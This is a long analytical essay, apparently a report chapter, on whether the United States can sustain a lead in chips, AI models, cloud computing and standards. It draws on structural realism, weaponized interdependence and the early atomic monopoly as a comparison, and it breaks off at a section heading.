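# Digital unipolarity: whether the United States can keep control of chips, AI models, cloud computing and technical standards

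## What digital unipolarity means and what would show it

Digital unipolarity is a scenario in which the United States keeps an overwhelming lead in four areas at once: making advanced computer chips, building the most capable AI models, running cloud data centres, and setting the technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. Unipolarity is a term from international relations, where a pole is a state in the top rank of power. One such state makes a system unipolar, two make it bipolar, and more make it multipolar. Scholars have long used these words for the overall standing of countries. Applying them to computing alone is newer, and it leaves open what such a lead would consist of and whether it could last.

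The answers matter to anyone who depends on American technology, including most governments. A state that decides who may buy AI chips can slow another state's AI industry and the military work that relies on it. A state whose companies run other countries' servers may be able to read the data on those servers or shut them down. Other governments must therefore choose whether to keep buying American technology, pay for their own alternatives or turn to China. Their choice depends on how long they expect the American lead to last. It also affects how long the lead lasts, because a country that fears being cut off has a reason to fund a substitute.

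### Three scenarios and four indicators

*Algorithmic Sovereignty and the Reconfiguration of International Power* (Muhanna, 2026) describes digital unipolarity as one of three possible futures. Muhanna, a political scientist at the University of Kufa in Iraq, derives all three from the same four variables. The first is semiconductor dominance, which covers chip design, fabrication and fabrication equipment. The second is AI innovation, which covers research, access to computing power and frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time). The third and fourth are command of international technology standards and the alignment of allies into blocs.

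| | Digital unipolarity | Technological bipolarity | Distributed multipolarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US-centred dominance | Parity between the US and China | Production in many regions |
| AI innovation | US lead at the frontier | Parallel US and Chinese ecosystems | Several centres |
| Standards | One regime, aligned with the US | Competing blocs | Overlapping layers of regulation |
| Alliances | Hierarchical | Bloc against bloc | Fluid, issue by issue |
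| Early signs | US control of sub-3nm fabrication; US firms still ahead in AI models; little Chinese innovation in EUV or later lithography; one transatlantic regulatory regime | A Chinese breakthrough in lithography tools; wider use of Chinese standards abroad; rival 6G coalitions; systematic export bans between blocs | Advanced factories in Europe and India; independent AI models outside the US and China; stronger multilateral bodies; fewer bloc-only technology regimes |

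In Muhanna's unipolar future, the United States brings advanced chipmaking home or coordinates it with allies, stays ahead in frontier models, expands its cloud companies and prevails in the standards bodies. It does this with the help of subsidies and export controls, which are legal rules requiring a government licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. Muhanna projects the three futures from changes in the variables but gives no dates, thresholds or probabilities, which makes the indicators harder to use.

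The AI model indicator does not distinguish a two-year American lead from a two-month one, although a two-month lead would give Washington very little to withhold. The lithography indicator measures a rival's failure instead of an American success, and "innovation" could mean a laboratory prototype or a machine in continuous factory use. The regulatory indicator is more deeply flawed, because Europe and America could converge on a single set of digital rules that Europe wrote. In the multipolar scenario, Muhanna cites the "Brussels Effect", the European Union's ability to shape conduct abroad through regulation, as a form of power that needs no hardware. Convergence on European rules would therefore satisfy an indicator of American dominance while being evidence against that dominance.

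None of the four indicators measures cloud computing, and it is not among the four driving variables. Yet Muhanna makes the growth of American cloud infrastructure a condition of digital unipolarity and compares dependence on hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, with the maritime chokepoints of earlier centuries. The article gives market shares for 2023 that put American companies together above 65 per cent, but its text assigns Google about 4 per cent and China's Alibaba about 10, while its table reverses the two figures. A working indicator would have to record the American share of the market and whether a foreign government could move its work elsewhere if it had to.

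Alliances are a driving variable but have no indicator of their own, beyond what the transatlantic regime implies. The most concrete recent evidence is Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in late 2025 to secure supply chains for AI. Washington introduced a related joint statement on AI in June 2026, and it had 35 signatories by August, according to *揭开“硅和平联盟”的虚伪面纱* ("Lifting the hypocritical veil of the Pax Silica alliance") (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Citing foreign press reports, the commentary adds that the State Department was drafting a letter warning signatories that they would lose their place if they joined a competing framework, three months after a senior American official had said nobody needed to choose sides. The commentary is openly hostile, and its account of the letter is second-hand.

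Even if the report is accurate, it does not settle whether the alliance is evidence of unipolarity or of American decline. On Muhanna's scheme, a hierarchical bloc under Washington is a feature of unipolarity. Seyidbayli, in *U.S.-China digital rivalry and the struggle to shape the world's next order*, sees the same coalition as a sign of decline. Seyidbayli draws on hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state willing to provide shared goods such as common standards and open trade. A state secure in that role can offer these goods to everyone. On this reading, a state that starts reserving them for a limited group is defending its authority over the rules because it can no longer supply the world alone. Counting the alliance's members cannot decide between the two readings, but it would help to know whether members stay when they lose Chinese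 business by doing so.

### From a chip design to an AI model

Two of the four indicators concern chipmaking, and understanding them requires knowing the steps that lead from a chip's design to an AI model. First, engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic, using electronic design automation software, a field that American companies dominate. The most important designs here are for AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The leading designers of accelerators, Nvidia and AMD, are both American. Neither manufactures its own chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

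A foundry prints circuits with lithography machines, which shine light through or off a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive film, leaving the pattern in the film. The foundry then etches the pattern into the wafer, adds material and repeats the process for each layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. A foundry can print finer lines than a DUV machine allows in a single exposure by exposing one layer several times, but this adds steps and defects. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

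Taiwan leads in fabrication. Muhanna, relying on Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, credits the Taiwanese foundry TSMC with over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips as of 2023, counting everything below 7 nanometres. The indicator is narrower and covers only sub-3nm chips. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, though the number no longer corresponds to any measured part of the chip. The first generation that counts as sub-3nm is the 2 nm-class, which follows "3 nm". A country could therefore make a large share of the chips below 7 nm without making any in the 2 nm-class.

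A finished wafer must go through advanced packaging before it can become an accelerator. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips and joins a processor closely to stacks of memory in a single unit, because an AI processor sits idle while it waits for data from distant memory. The packaging plant may be in a different country from the foundry, so a chip may have to cross a border before anyone can use it.

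Thousands of accelerators are then installed in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between them. Some data centres belong to AI developers, but many belong to hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing by the hour. Developers use the accelerators to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well. The trained model is a file that the developer can keep on its own servers and sell access to, or publish as an open-weight model for anyone to download and run. A developer cannot recall a model once it is published, whereas the maker of a lithography machine can still withhold the spare parts and engineers the machine needs.

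Standards run alongside this chain. A phone made in one country connects to a network built in another because both makers follow the same specifications. Companies and governments negotiate these in bodies such as 3GPP, which writes the rules for mobile networks, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

### Four meanings of control

Muhanna's first indicator refers to American "control" of sub-3nm fabrication. "Control" can mean at least four things, and the chain just described shows that a country can easily have some kinds of control without others.

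Control can mean *location*, that is, having the plant on American soil. Location protects against a blockade or an earthquake overseas, and it puts the plant's buildings and machines within reach of American courts. But it does not bring over the parent company's research, its most experienced engineers or its supply of chemicals and parts.

It can also mean *ownership* by an American company. Nvidia's chip designs are American in this sense even when a foreign foundry makes the chips. But a company that wants to sell to China may fight a government that wants to stop it. Ownership therefore helps Washington only to the extent that the law requires the company to cooperate or the company chooses to.

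*Denial* is the legal power to stop a supply. The United States can refuse a licence for an American chip, and it can sometimes also restrict foreign goods, when they contain American technology or when an ally agrees to act. For EUV, Muhanna's table on semiconductors lists only this kind of power, which it describes as "indirect control via alliance network".

*Replacement* concerns what the United States could do if it lost a supplier itself. It is the most demanding of the four tests and the one that official announcements about new factories address least often. The tests can give very different results, as they do for EUV machines. ASML, a Dutch company, assembles the machines in the Netherlands, so they are not American by location or ownership. They are partly American by denial, since the Dutch government has restricted their export under American pressure. The United States is no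 better placed than anyone else to replace them, because there is no second supplier. Muhanna's unipolar scenario, which allows for "allied coordination" as well as domestic factories, rests largely on denial and relies on allies for the rest.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

The classic account of denial, Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), predates the chip controls. It argues that states can turn economic networks into means of coercion because those networks have hubs, which are nodes, such as banks or servers, with far more connections than the rest. New users tend to join the service that already has the most users, a central firm learns faster than its rivals, and routing everything through a few intermediaries is cheap. Businesses pursuing efficiency therefore build networks around a handful of hubs, and once those exist, no single customer gains much by leaving.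 Liberal scholars of globalisation had instead expected networks to spread power around. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for instance, argued that lopsided networks would even out as newcomers filled the gaps.

Hubs have physical locations, and a state with authority over one can use it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, later defined this idea, weaponized interdependence, as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

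Besides its position in the network, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the orders. If the important hubs are in several countries, those countries have to agree. Farrell and Newman test this on SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT and cut others off from it, as long as they acted together. The United States could monitor the internet without anyone's consent, because so much traffic and so many large platforms fell under its jurisdiction, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. American market size and military strength were the same in both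 cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Chips fit this theory only in part. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains in a footnote, saying that anecdotal evidence suggested a similar process there, and they exclude ordinary commodities that many suppliers sell. A foundry or a lithography firm is a chokepoint because nobody else can do its work. That is closer to the older idea of dependence on a supplier without a substitute than to a network of messages. A cloud provider fits the theory better, since it holds its customers' data and can suspend their accounts. An open-weight model hardly fits, because once the file is on someone else's computer, its maker can neither observe its use nor withdraw it.

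The theory also implies that using a hub against rivals can push them to build alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that served world trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman cite both histories as precedents. They hold that networks resist disruption in the short to medium term but may change in the longer term, so any claim that American control is durable depends on how long that resistance lasts.

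### A Chinese account of the same lead

Chinese writers describe a similar structure but use a harsher term, "digital hegemony". Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, discusses it in *促进全球发展必须破除数字霸权* ("Promoting global development requires breaking digital hegemony"), which *Qiushi* published on 1 July (Cai 2026). Cai argues that American digital hegemony rests on four pillars: key technologies, platform ecosystems, data, and rules and standards. Cai places chips, design software and AI models in the first pillar and cloud in the second, noting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Muhanna has no indicator for cloud, but Cai treats it as one of the main channels of American reach.

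Cai also explains how the pillars support one another, which is missing from Muhanna's list. In this account, technology gives American firms a product to sell, platforms carry it into foreign markets, the data those platforms gather improve the technology, and rules against keeping data at home protect the arrangement. If Cai is right, a challenger who breaks one pillar gains less than it expects, because the other three help to rebuild it. Cai offers little evidence for this loop, and says little about the steps in the chain outside the United States, except to complain that Washington pushed the Netherlands to restrict lithography exports.

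The greatest weakness of Cai's article is that it treats American companies and the American state as a single actor, as Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, a translation with commentary, points out. The commentary cites Anthropic's and Nvidia's recent disputes with Washington as counterexamples. In the vocabulary above, Cai treats ownership as if it were denial. The commentary also reads the article as evidence of policy, because *Qiushi* is written primarily for Chinese officials, and infers that Beijing will keep paying for domestic substitutes even if Washington relaxes its controls.

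### Whether a digital pole is possible

Muhanna presents digital unipolarity as an extension of structural realism, the theory that Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that very different states behave in similar ways because of the structure of the system they share. The first element of that structure is anarchy, by which he meant the absence of any government above states, not disorder. Without a government to protect them, states must look after themselves. The second element is the distribution of capabilities across states, which is a property of the system rather than of any one state, much as the number of firms is a property of a market. Polarity is the number of states at the top of that distribution.

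For Waltz, a state's rank depends on its score on all of these together: population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Muhanna quotes this list to show that what counts as a capability is open and can include chips and algorithms. But Muhanna leaves out Waltz's warning, just before the list on the same page, that the economic, military and other capabilities of nations "cannot be sectored and separately weighed". Waltz argued that states in a self-help world use whatever they have in combination, and that excelling in one respect does not put them in the top rank.

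The supply chain illustrates the warning. If each sector had its own poles, the Netherlands would be the sole pole of lithography and Taiwan the sole pole of advanced fabrication, yet no one counts either among the great powers. Conversely, Waltz counted the Soviet Union as one of two poles although its economy was much smaller than the American one. Muhanna writes that dominance in computing may produce "technological unipolarity" within a broader multipolar world, but Waltz's theory has no place for unipolarity in a single sector.

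A weaker version of the scenario is still defensible. A lead in chips, models, cloud and standards may raise a state's economic and military capability, and so its overall rank, and Muhanna can reasonably compare computing with industrial output in the nineteenth century. Or the lead may be a very high concentration in one sector, which gives the state the kind of leverage that Farrell and Newman describe without making it a pole. In either case, the United States could lose its lead in a single technology without losing its primacy, and keeping that lead would not prove that it has primacy.

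The distinction also affects how the theory can be tested. Structural realists expect states to balance against a stronger state, by building up their own capabilities or joining with others, because they see concentrated power as a danger however it has been used so far. From Farrell and Newman's argument, one would expect states to act when they have been cut off or when a cut-off seems near. Both explanations would lead one to expect China to spend heavily on its own lithography machines and Europe to look for its own cloud, but they differ on timing. If such efforts were well under way before Washington closed any chokepoint, that would support the realist explanation. If they begin or surge after a cut-off, and if friendly states mostly hedge by keeping their American supplier while they develop an alternative, then states are reacting to how the United States uses its lead more than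 to the size of that lead.

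## The United States after 1991: do realists expect one dominant power to last?

Kenneth Waltz developed structural realism when the world had two dominant powers. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left only the United States, and scholars could now test the theory on a state with no rival to check it. Most expected its dominance to be brief. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro describes this as the prevailing view throughout the 1990s and cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of a "unipolar moment". More than thirty years after the Soviet collapse, scholars still disagree about whether that moment is over. Only some of their arguments apply to a lead in computing.

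### Why Waltz and Layne expected a short reign

Waltz first published a forecast in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) and returned to it in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). In the later paper, he called unipolarity the "least durable of international configurations" for two reasons. Dominant powers take on too many tasks beyond their own borders, which weakens them in the long run. Weaker states also cannot know how a dominant power will behave later, so some balance against it even if it behaves well now. Waltz's examples include Charles V, the sixteenth-century Habsburg ruler, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Each sought dominance, and other states combined against him.

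Waltz's main example of American overreach was the eastward expansion of NATO, which he thought weakly justified and likely to push Russia towards China. Some realists had expected NATO to dissolve once the Soviet threat had gone. Waltz explained that it survived mainly because the United States wanted it to, and that realists had underestimated "America's folly". "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states," he wrote, and a state stronger than any other can ignore the pressure for some time without suffering for it. The theory is therefore least useful for predicting what the leading state itself will do. In computing, it cannot be used to predict whether Washington will tighten its export controls, relax them or trade them away.

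Waltz gave no date for the end of unipolarity, but Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) predicted that new great powers would rise and make the world multipolar between 2000 and 2010. Layne was also arguing against the US strategy of preserving unipolarity. In March 1992 the *New York Times* had obtained a draft Pentagon planning document. The draft said that the United States should take enough account of other industrial countries' interests to discourage them from challenging its leadership, and should deter possible competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. The Pentagon dropped the aim of preserving unipolarity from later drafts, but Layne thought the leaked version showed what officials really believed. In *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), he gave that strategy perhaps another decade.

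Neither forecast came true on time. Layne (2006) looked back at his own 1993 article and Waltz's in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* and wrote, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He still stood by the reasoning and thought that China's rise might yet bear it out. He gave three explanations for why the predictions had failed. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. The most likely challengers, Russia, China, Germany and Japan, all had internal problems that held them back. And it had proved harder to balance against a state that was already dominant than to stop one that was still rising.

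Waltz had already given a version of the second explanation. Earlier great wars left several great powers that could form a new balance, whereas the Cold War left only one. He also conceded that a dominant power can suppress balancing, as the United States had done in Europe, where governments preferred a distant leader to one next door. These amendments are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test, as Waltz acknowledged. His theory deals with the pressures on states and leaves their responses to theories of how governments work, so it can predict that a balance will return but not when. No single year without a balance could therefore prove the prediction wrong. He added that the new balance would seem to come slowly to people living through it and quickly to historians.

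Some of Waltz's more specific forecasts were more accurate than others. He listed four candidates for great-power rank: China, Japan, Russia in a more distant future, and either the European Union or a coalition under Germany. In 2000 he thought Japan was closer to that rank than China, and he expected its reluctance to own nuclear weapons to fade with the memory of the Second World War. Japan built none in the next 25 years. Waltz was more accurate about China, which he expected to emerge as a great power "even without trying very hard" as long as it stayed united and competently governed.

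If China rose mainly because it was a very large, poor country that grew quickly, the end of unipolarity would confirm Waltz's conclusion but not his explanation, which is that states fear concentrated power. The same ambiguity affects chips and AI models. A Chinese firm may build a better product to make money or because Beijing wants to escape dependence on the United States, and the product alone doesn't show which.

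Layne's later work makes the distinction more important because it broadens what counts as balancing. He accepted "economic prebalancing", an idea that other scholars had already debated, as a form of balancing in which a state closes the economic and technological gap before building up its arms. Layne put China in this category and took Beijing's language of "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that its leaders feared American preventive action. He added his own idea of "leash-slipping", in which states that do not fear an American attack build up their military strength so that they can run an independent foreign policy. Both ideas have obvious counterparts in computing. But almost every government wants a more advanced economy, and if any investment in technology counts as prebalancing, no evidence could disprove the theory. A stricter test would look for spending that a purely commercial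 buyer would refuse, such as paying more for a domestic chip when a better American one is available.

Muhanna writes that, in structural realist terms, unipolarity persists when one state keeps an overwhelming concentration of capabilities, and cites the passage on ranking states in Waltz's 1979 book. This is sound as a definition, but as a forecast it contradicts Waltz, who held that such a concentration sets off the reactions that end it. William Wohlforth is the realist to cite for a lasting American lead.

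### The case for a lasting lead

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity is both durable and peaceful. In his view, states respond differently to the distribution of power once it becomes extreme. In a passage that Layne quotes, he describes a threshold of power beyond which other states would lose too much by opposing the strongest one. As a state's power grows toward that threshold, others have more reason to resist it, but they give up once it crosses the threshold.

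Wohlforth thought the United States was above that threshold because of the size of its lead across all the main kinds of capability and its position between two oceans. He thought unipolarity could end if other states formed an alliance, a region integrated until it acted as one power, or rivals grew faster, but he did not expect any of these to change the structure soon. He considered alliances a particularly poor substitute for a single strong state because they produce and use power less efficiently.

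Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, measured the United States' lead over other powers. The country was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, yet this would take only 3.5 per cent of its GDP. It spent three times as much on military research and development as the next six powers combined, and its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. They were most struck that one country led in everything at once. Nineteenth-century Britain had the leading navy and the most trade, but France and Russia both outspent it on arms, and by the early 1870s the United States already matched its 24 per cent share of the output of the six leading powers.

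In this argument, geography helps protect American dominance because governments usually worry more about their neighbours than about the global balance of power. An American build-up puts no army on a rival's border, but China, Russia, Germany and Japan cannot arm against the United States without becoming an immediate threat to the countries around them. Those countries would respond first and help contain the challenger before it could match American strength.

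A coalition against the United States would also find it hard to act together. One government commands American power, while a coalition would have to agree on who pays, who leads and what risks to run. Several of the possible members had been American allies for decades and would have to give up the benefits of those alliances. Brooks and Wohlforth add that several coalitions in history stopped a state from becoming dominant, but subordinate states have never joined forces to topple one that already was. They regarded the anti-American partnerships of the 1990s as mostly talk. Most major powers had cut military spending as a share of GDP since 1995, which suggested that they were not preparing to balance against the United States.

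Only part of this argument about military power applies to digital technology. The last point applies well, since a government that runs its ministries on American cloud services would lose a working arrangement if it switched, and the alternative may be worse for years. But oceans don't protect a lead in software, and the most advanced foundries are in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. The collective-action argument partly reverses, because the United States has to hold a coalition together while China can act alone. Washington needs the Dutch government to keep China from buying the best lithography machines, and it needs a Taiwanese company to get the best chips.

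Some of the 2002 evidence is also dated. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that half of China's labour force worked in agriculture and that the United States spent more than twenty times as much as China on technological development in the 1990s. They expected big, poor countries such as China and India to need at least a generation to become rich, and most of a generation has now passed.

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro bases the case for durability on nuclear weapons instead. A state with an arsenal that can survive a first strike can already deter an attack on its homeland, so fear of conquest gives it much less reason to balance further by matching the leader's ships and aircraft. Waltz had already made part of this argument. In his 2000 article, he wrote that deterrence is easier to achieve than most Americans suppose, and that China could easily reach nuclear parity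 if it had not done so already. By parity he meant only a force able to strike back.

Monteiro's second condition is the leader's strategy. Nuclear weapons protect a state's territory, but not the economic growth on which its long-term security depends. Other major powers have little reason to challenge a leader that leaves room for their economies to grow, but if it tries to hold them back, they have a reason to build up their forces despite having nuclear weapons. On this argument, American primacy can last if the United States stays engaged in the world and accommodates China's growth.

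The theorists' arguments have different implications for export controls. Wohlforth thought the main danger to unipolarity was that the United States would fail to stay involved abroad. Waltz thought that the effort to maintain dominance was "the surest way to undermine it". Monteiro's position depends on what the controls do. A narrow ban on chips for weapons would leave Chinese growth alone, whereas a broad ban on the computing that a modern economy needs would look to Beijing like an attempt to stop it growing. Wohlforth's threshold suggests that China would resent a broad ban just as much but could not do much about it. A state's ability to respond depends on how hard the technology is to reproduce.

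### Whether a challenger can catch up

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth no longer said that little had changed since the 1990s, a view they associated with several earlier works, including their own *World Out of Balance* (2008). They now placed China in a class by itself, above Germany, Japan and Russia but "nowhere near a peer of the United States". They argued that China differed from earlier rising powers in three ways: its technology was much further behind the leader's, it had a larger military gap to close, and turning economic output into modern military power had become much harder.

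The Soviet Union illustrates the third difference. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that in the middle of the twentieth century it could compete with the United States by massively increasing its raw industrial inputs. By the end of the century that no longer worked, because military strength had come to depend on complex technology and on taking part in a globalised economy. The standard indexes of national power did not capture this change, so they overstated Soviet strength. A count of chip factories or patents could mislead in the same way.

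Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the growing complexity of weapons has made them harder to imitate. In their view, it has removed most of the advantage that many scholars had assumed latecomers gain by copying what the leader paid to invent. An advanced fighter contains a vast number of parts that must work together under extreme conditions. Much of the knowledge needed to make them do so comes from long practice, and spies cannot steal it by copying files. The article compares China with Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage and far better access to foreign technology than Germany had.

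An EUV machine resembles the F-22 in this respect, so if the argument holds, money and stolen designs will not be enough to produce a rival machine quickly. The argument applies less well to AI models. Training one also takes practical skill, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the working product and does not need to rebuild it from a description. A lead in lithography could therefore last much longer than a lead in models, even if the same government tries to protect both.

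Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) questions how much it matters which country develops a technology first. In the more familiar account, a country gets ahead by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits. Ding argues that the important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity or computing, which raise productivity in almost every industry but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads them fastest through its economy gains most, and that depends on having many engineers with ordinary skills as well as a few brilliant inventors.

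Two of the cases Ding examines fit the older account poorly. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, yet the United States became more powerful because it applied machine tools and standardised manufacturing across its economy. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip but did not overtake the United States, which adopted computers faster in the rest of its economy.

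Gilli and Gilli write about making advanced systems and Ding writes about using general technologies, so both could be right. China could remain unable to make the best chips and still gain more from AI than the United States if its factories and hospitals adopted good-enough models faster. It could also make the best chips and gain less because it adopted AI more slowly, so a Chinese model that matched the best American one would not by itself show that China was catching up economically. Muhanna's four indicators would miss both outcomes because they cover production and rules, not adoption.

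### One pole or two

By 2023, those who still considered the world unipolar saw themselves as a minority. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) wrote that most observers believed the unipolar moment had definitely ended. Many analysts called the system bipolar because of the size of China's economy, and even more thought it was multipolar or about to become so. China, Iran and Russia said the same. Brooks and Wohlforth disagreed with all of these views and argued that the system was still unipolar.

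Joshua Shifrinson, a scholar of American foreign policy, answered them in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023). He granted that the United States can balance against any one country more easily than that country can balance against it. But he argued that the existence of balancing, more than its intensity, shows how power is distributed. In the Cato Institute's version, he added that Washington's own behaviour suggests it faces growing constraints, and that the system is therefore not unipolar. He also noted that China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and has since become a major producer of chips.

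Shifrinson's evidence of Chinese progress is more persuasive than his inference from balancing. Waltz expected states to balance *because* the system was unipolar, so their balancing cannot show that unipolarity has ended. Since a weak state may try hard and still gain little capability, the number of poles depends on how much capability the effort has produced.

In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), Jennifer Lind pointed out that past great powers seldom equaled the strongest state of their day, and some were far behind it. She therefore used the historical record to set a threshold, instead of asking, as scholars often do, whether China equals the United States. She measured the economic and military capabilities of earlier great powers against those of the leading state, then held present-day countries to the same standard. China was the only candidate to meet it, so Lind concluded that the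 world is bipolar. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) also describes a move from one pole to two.

Brooks and Wohlforth had already offered a reply to this kind of finding in their 2016 article, which distinguishes great powers from superpowers and argues that only the United States has what it takes to be a superpower. On that view, China could pass every historical test for a great power and the system would still have only one state at the top. Monteiro's definition is also demanding, since it requires a state to sustain political and military operations unaided outside its own region. Lind's opponents can therefore accept much of her data and still count one pole. The two sides disagree mainly about how powerful a state must be to count as a pole, and Lind's threshold has the advantage of being based on states that historians already call great powers. If China must match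 American global reach to count, several nineteenth-century great powers would not have counted.

Nobody has a comparable historical record for computing from which to take a threshold. Anyone who calls the United States the only digital pole therefore has to say how large a lead they mean, and in what.

### Five expectations

Both camps can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Waltz can say that the balance has not returned yet, and Wohlforth can say that the gap had fallen below the threshold. The cases therefore need expectations that evidence could contradict, and five follow from the arguments above.

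1. China will balance internally. Waltz's theory implies that Beijing will pay for its own chips, machines and models even when American ones are better or cheaper, and that it will have started before Washington cut anything off. If China goes back to buying American products whenever it can, the expectation fails.

2. Allies will hedge. Layne's point that second-rank powers feel pressure both to align with the leader and to offset it suggests that Europe, Japan and the Gulf states will keep their American suppliers while paying for alternatives. Speeches about sovereignty do not count. As Brooks and Wohlforth insisted about the alliances of the 1990s, real balancing has real costs, so the evidence should be money spent, contracts moved or American requests refused.

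3. The technology will spread, but at different speeds. If Gilli and Gilli are right, rivals will take much longer to reproduce lithography machines and advanced factories than to match AI models. Ding's work adds a separate measure, which is how widely each economy uses the technology once it is available.

4. The United States will overuse its leverage. Waltz expected an unchecked power to take on too much and to frighten others even when it meant well. In computing, this would show up as controls that grow wider over time, allies who object to them, and customers who redesign their products to avoid American parts. Restraint in Washington would count against the expectation, as would broad controls that customers put up with.

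5. The gap will be so large that balancing fails. This is Wohlforth's threshold applied to a single sector, and it is compatible with heavy Chinese spending. What it rules out is success: after years of effort, the challenger should be as far behind as when it started, or further. Testing it requires a measure of the gap at two dates, in units that mean something to a buyer or a general, such as the number of chips produced, their performance, or the months between an American model and its nearest rival.

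## Two earlier American leads: the atomic bomb and memory chips

Two older American leads have already ended, so their outcomes can be used to test the five expectations. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In the 1970s American companies dominated the market for computer memory chips, but they lost it to Japan within about ten years. Muhanna writes that technological chokepoints give leverage "analogous to the nuclear monopoly during the early Cold War years". But the bomb itself was not a chokepoint, because the United States did not sell it and so had no customers to cut off. The closest thing to a chokepoint was uranium ore.

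### Uranium and secrecy

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to secure uranium for it and keep uranium from the Soviet Union. His staff gathered information on deposits in more than fifty countries, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up supplies. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. Groves (1945) reported in a December letter that the Trust's member countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output. That figure covered only countries already producing uranium, not ore that Soviet geologists might still find at home.

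Washington also tried to keep the knowledge secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing it even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. But the government had already published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project's science and history. It sold the report to the public, and Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions a copy that cost 35 cents. Soviet spies supplied much of what the report left out, and Ord's (2022) study of the first atomic bomb programmes describes their "dramatic success". In 1950, American intelligence analysts still believed that Moscow had gained nothing from espionage, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), by the CIA historian Donald Steury.

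### Why Washington expected more time

In October 1946, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, their *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. According to War on the Rocks, Groves had predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

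Steury traces the mistake to two assumptions. The analysts based their timetable on the American project, and they estimated Soviet uranium supplies from pre-war geological surveys. The surveys were right that Soviet ore was poor. It often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 per cent or more, but the Soviet programme used it anyway. By 1946 the programme was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about, and it also drew on mines in Czechoslovakia. A team of German specialists under Nikolaus Riehl turned ore into uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Soviet scientists also knew from the start that a bomb would work, which the Americans had needed to find out for themselves.

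The CIA had good evidence of this progress. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of such purity was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium. The analysts did this calculation but set it aside because they believed the Soviet Union did not have the ore. In effect, they trusted their embargo more than the evidence that it was failing. Anyone who estimates China's chip output from what export controls ought to allow risks the same error.

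The embargo may still have slowed the Soviet programme. The July 1948 estimate reported that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress a year earlier. Nobody knows how much of that delay came from the shortage of ore.

### What the monopoly achieved

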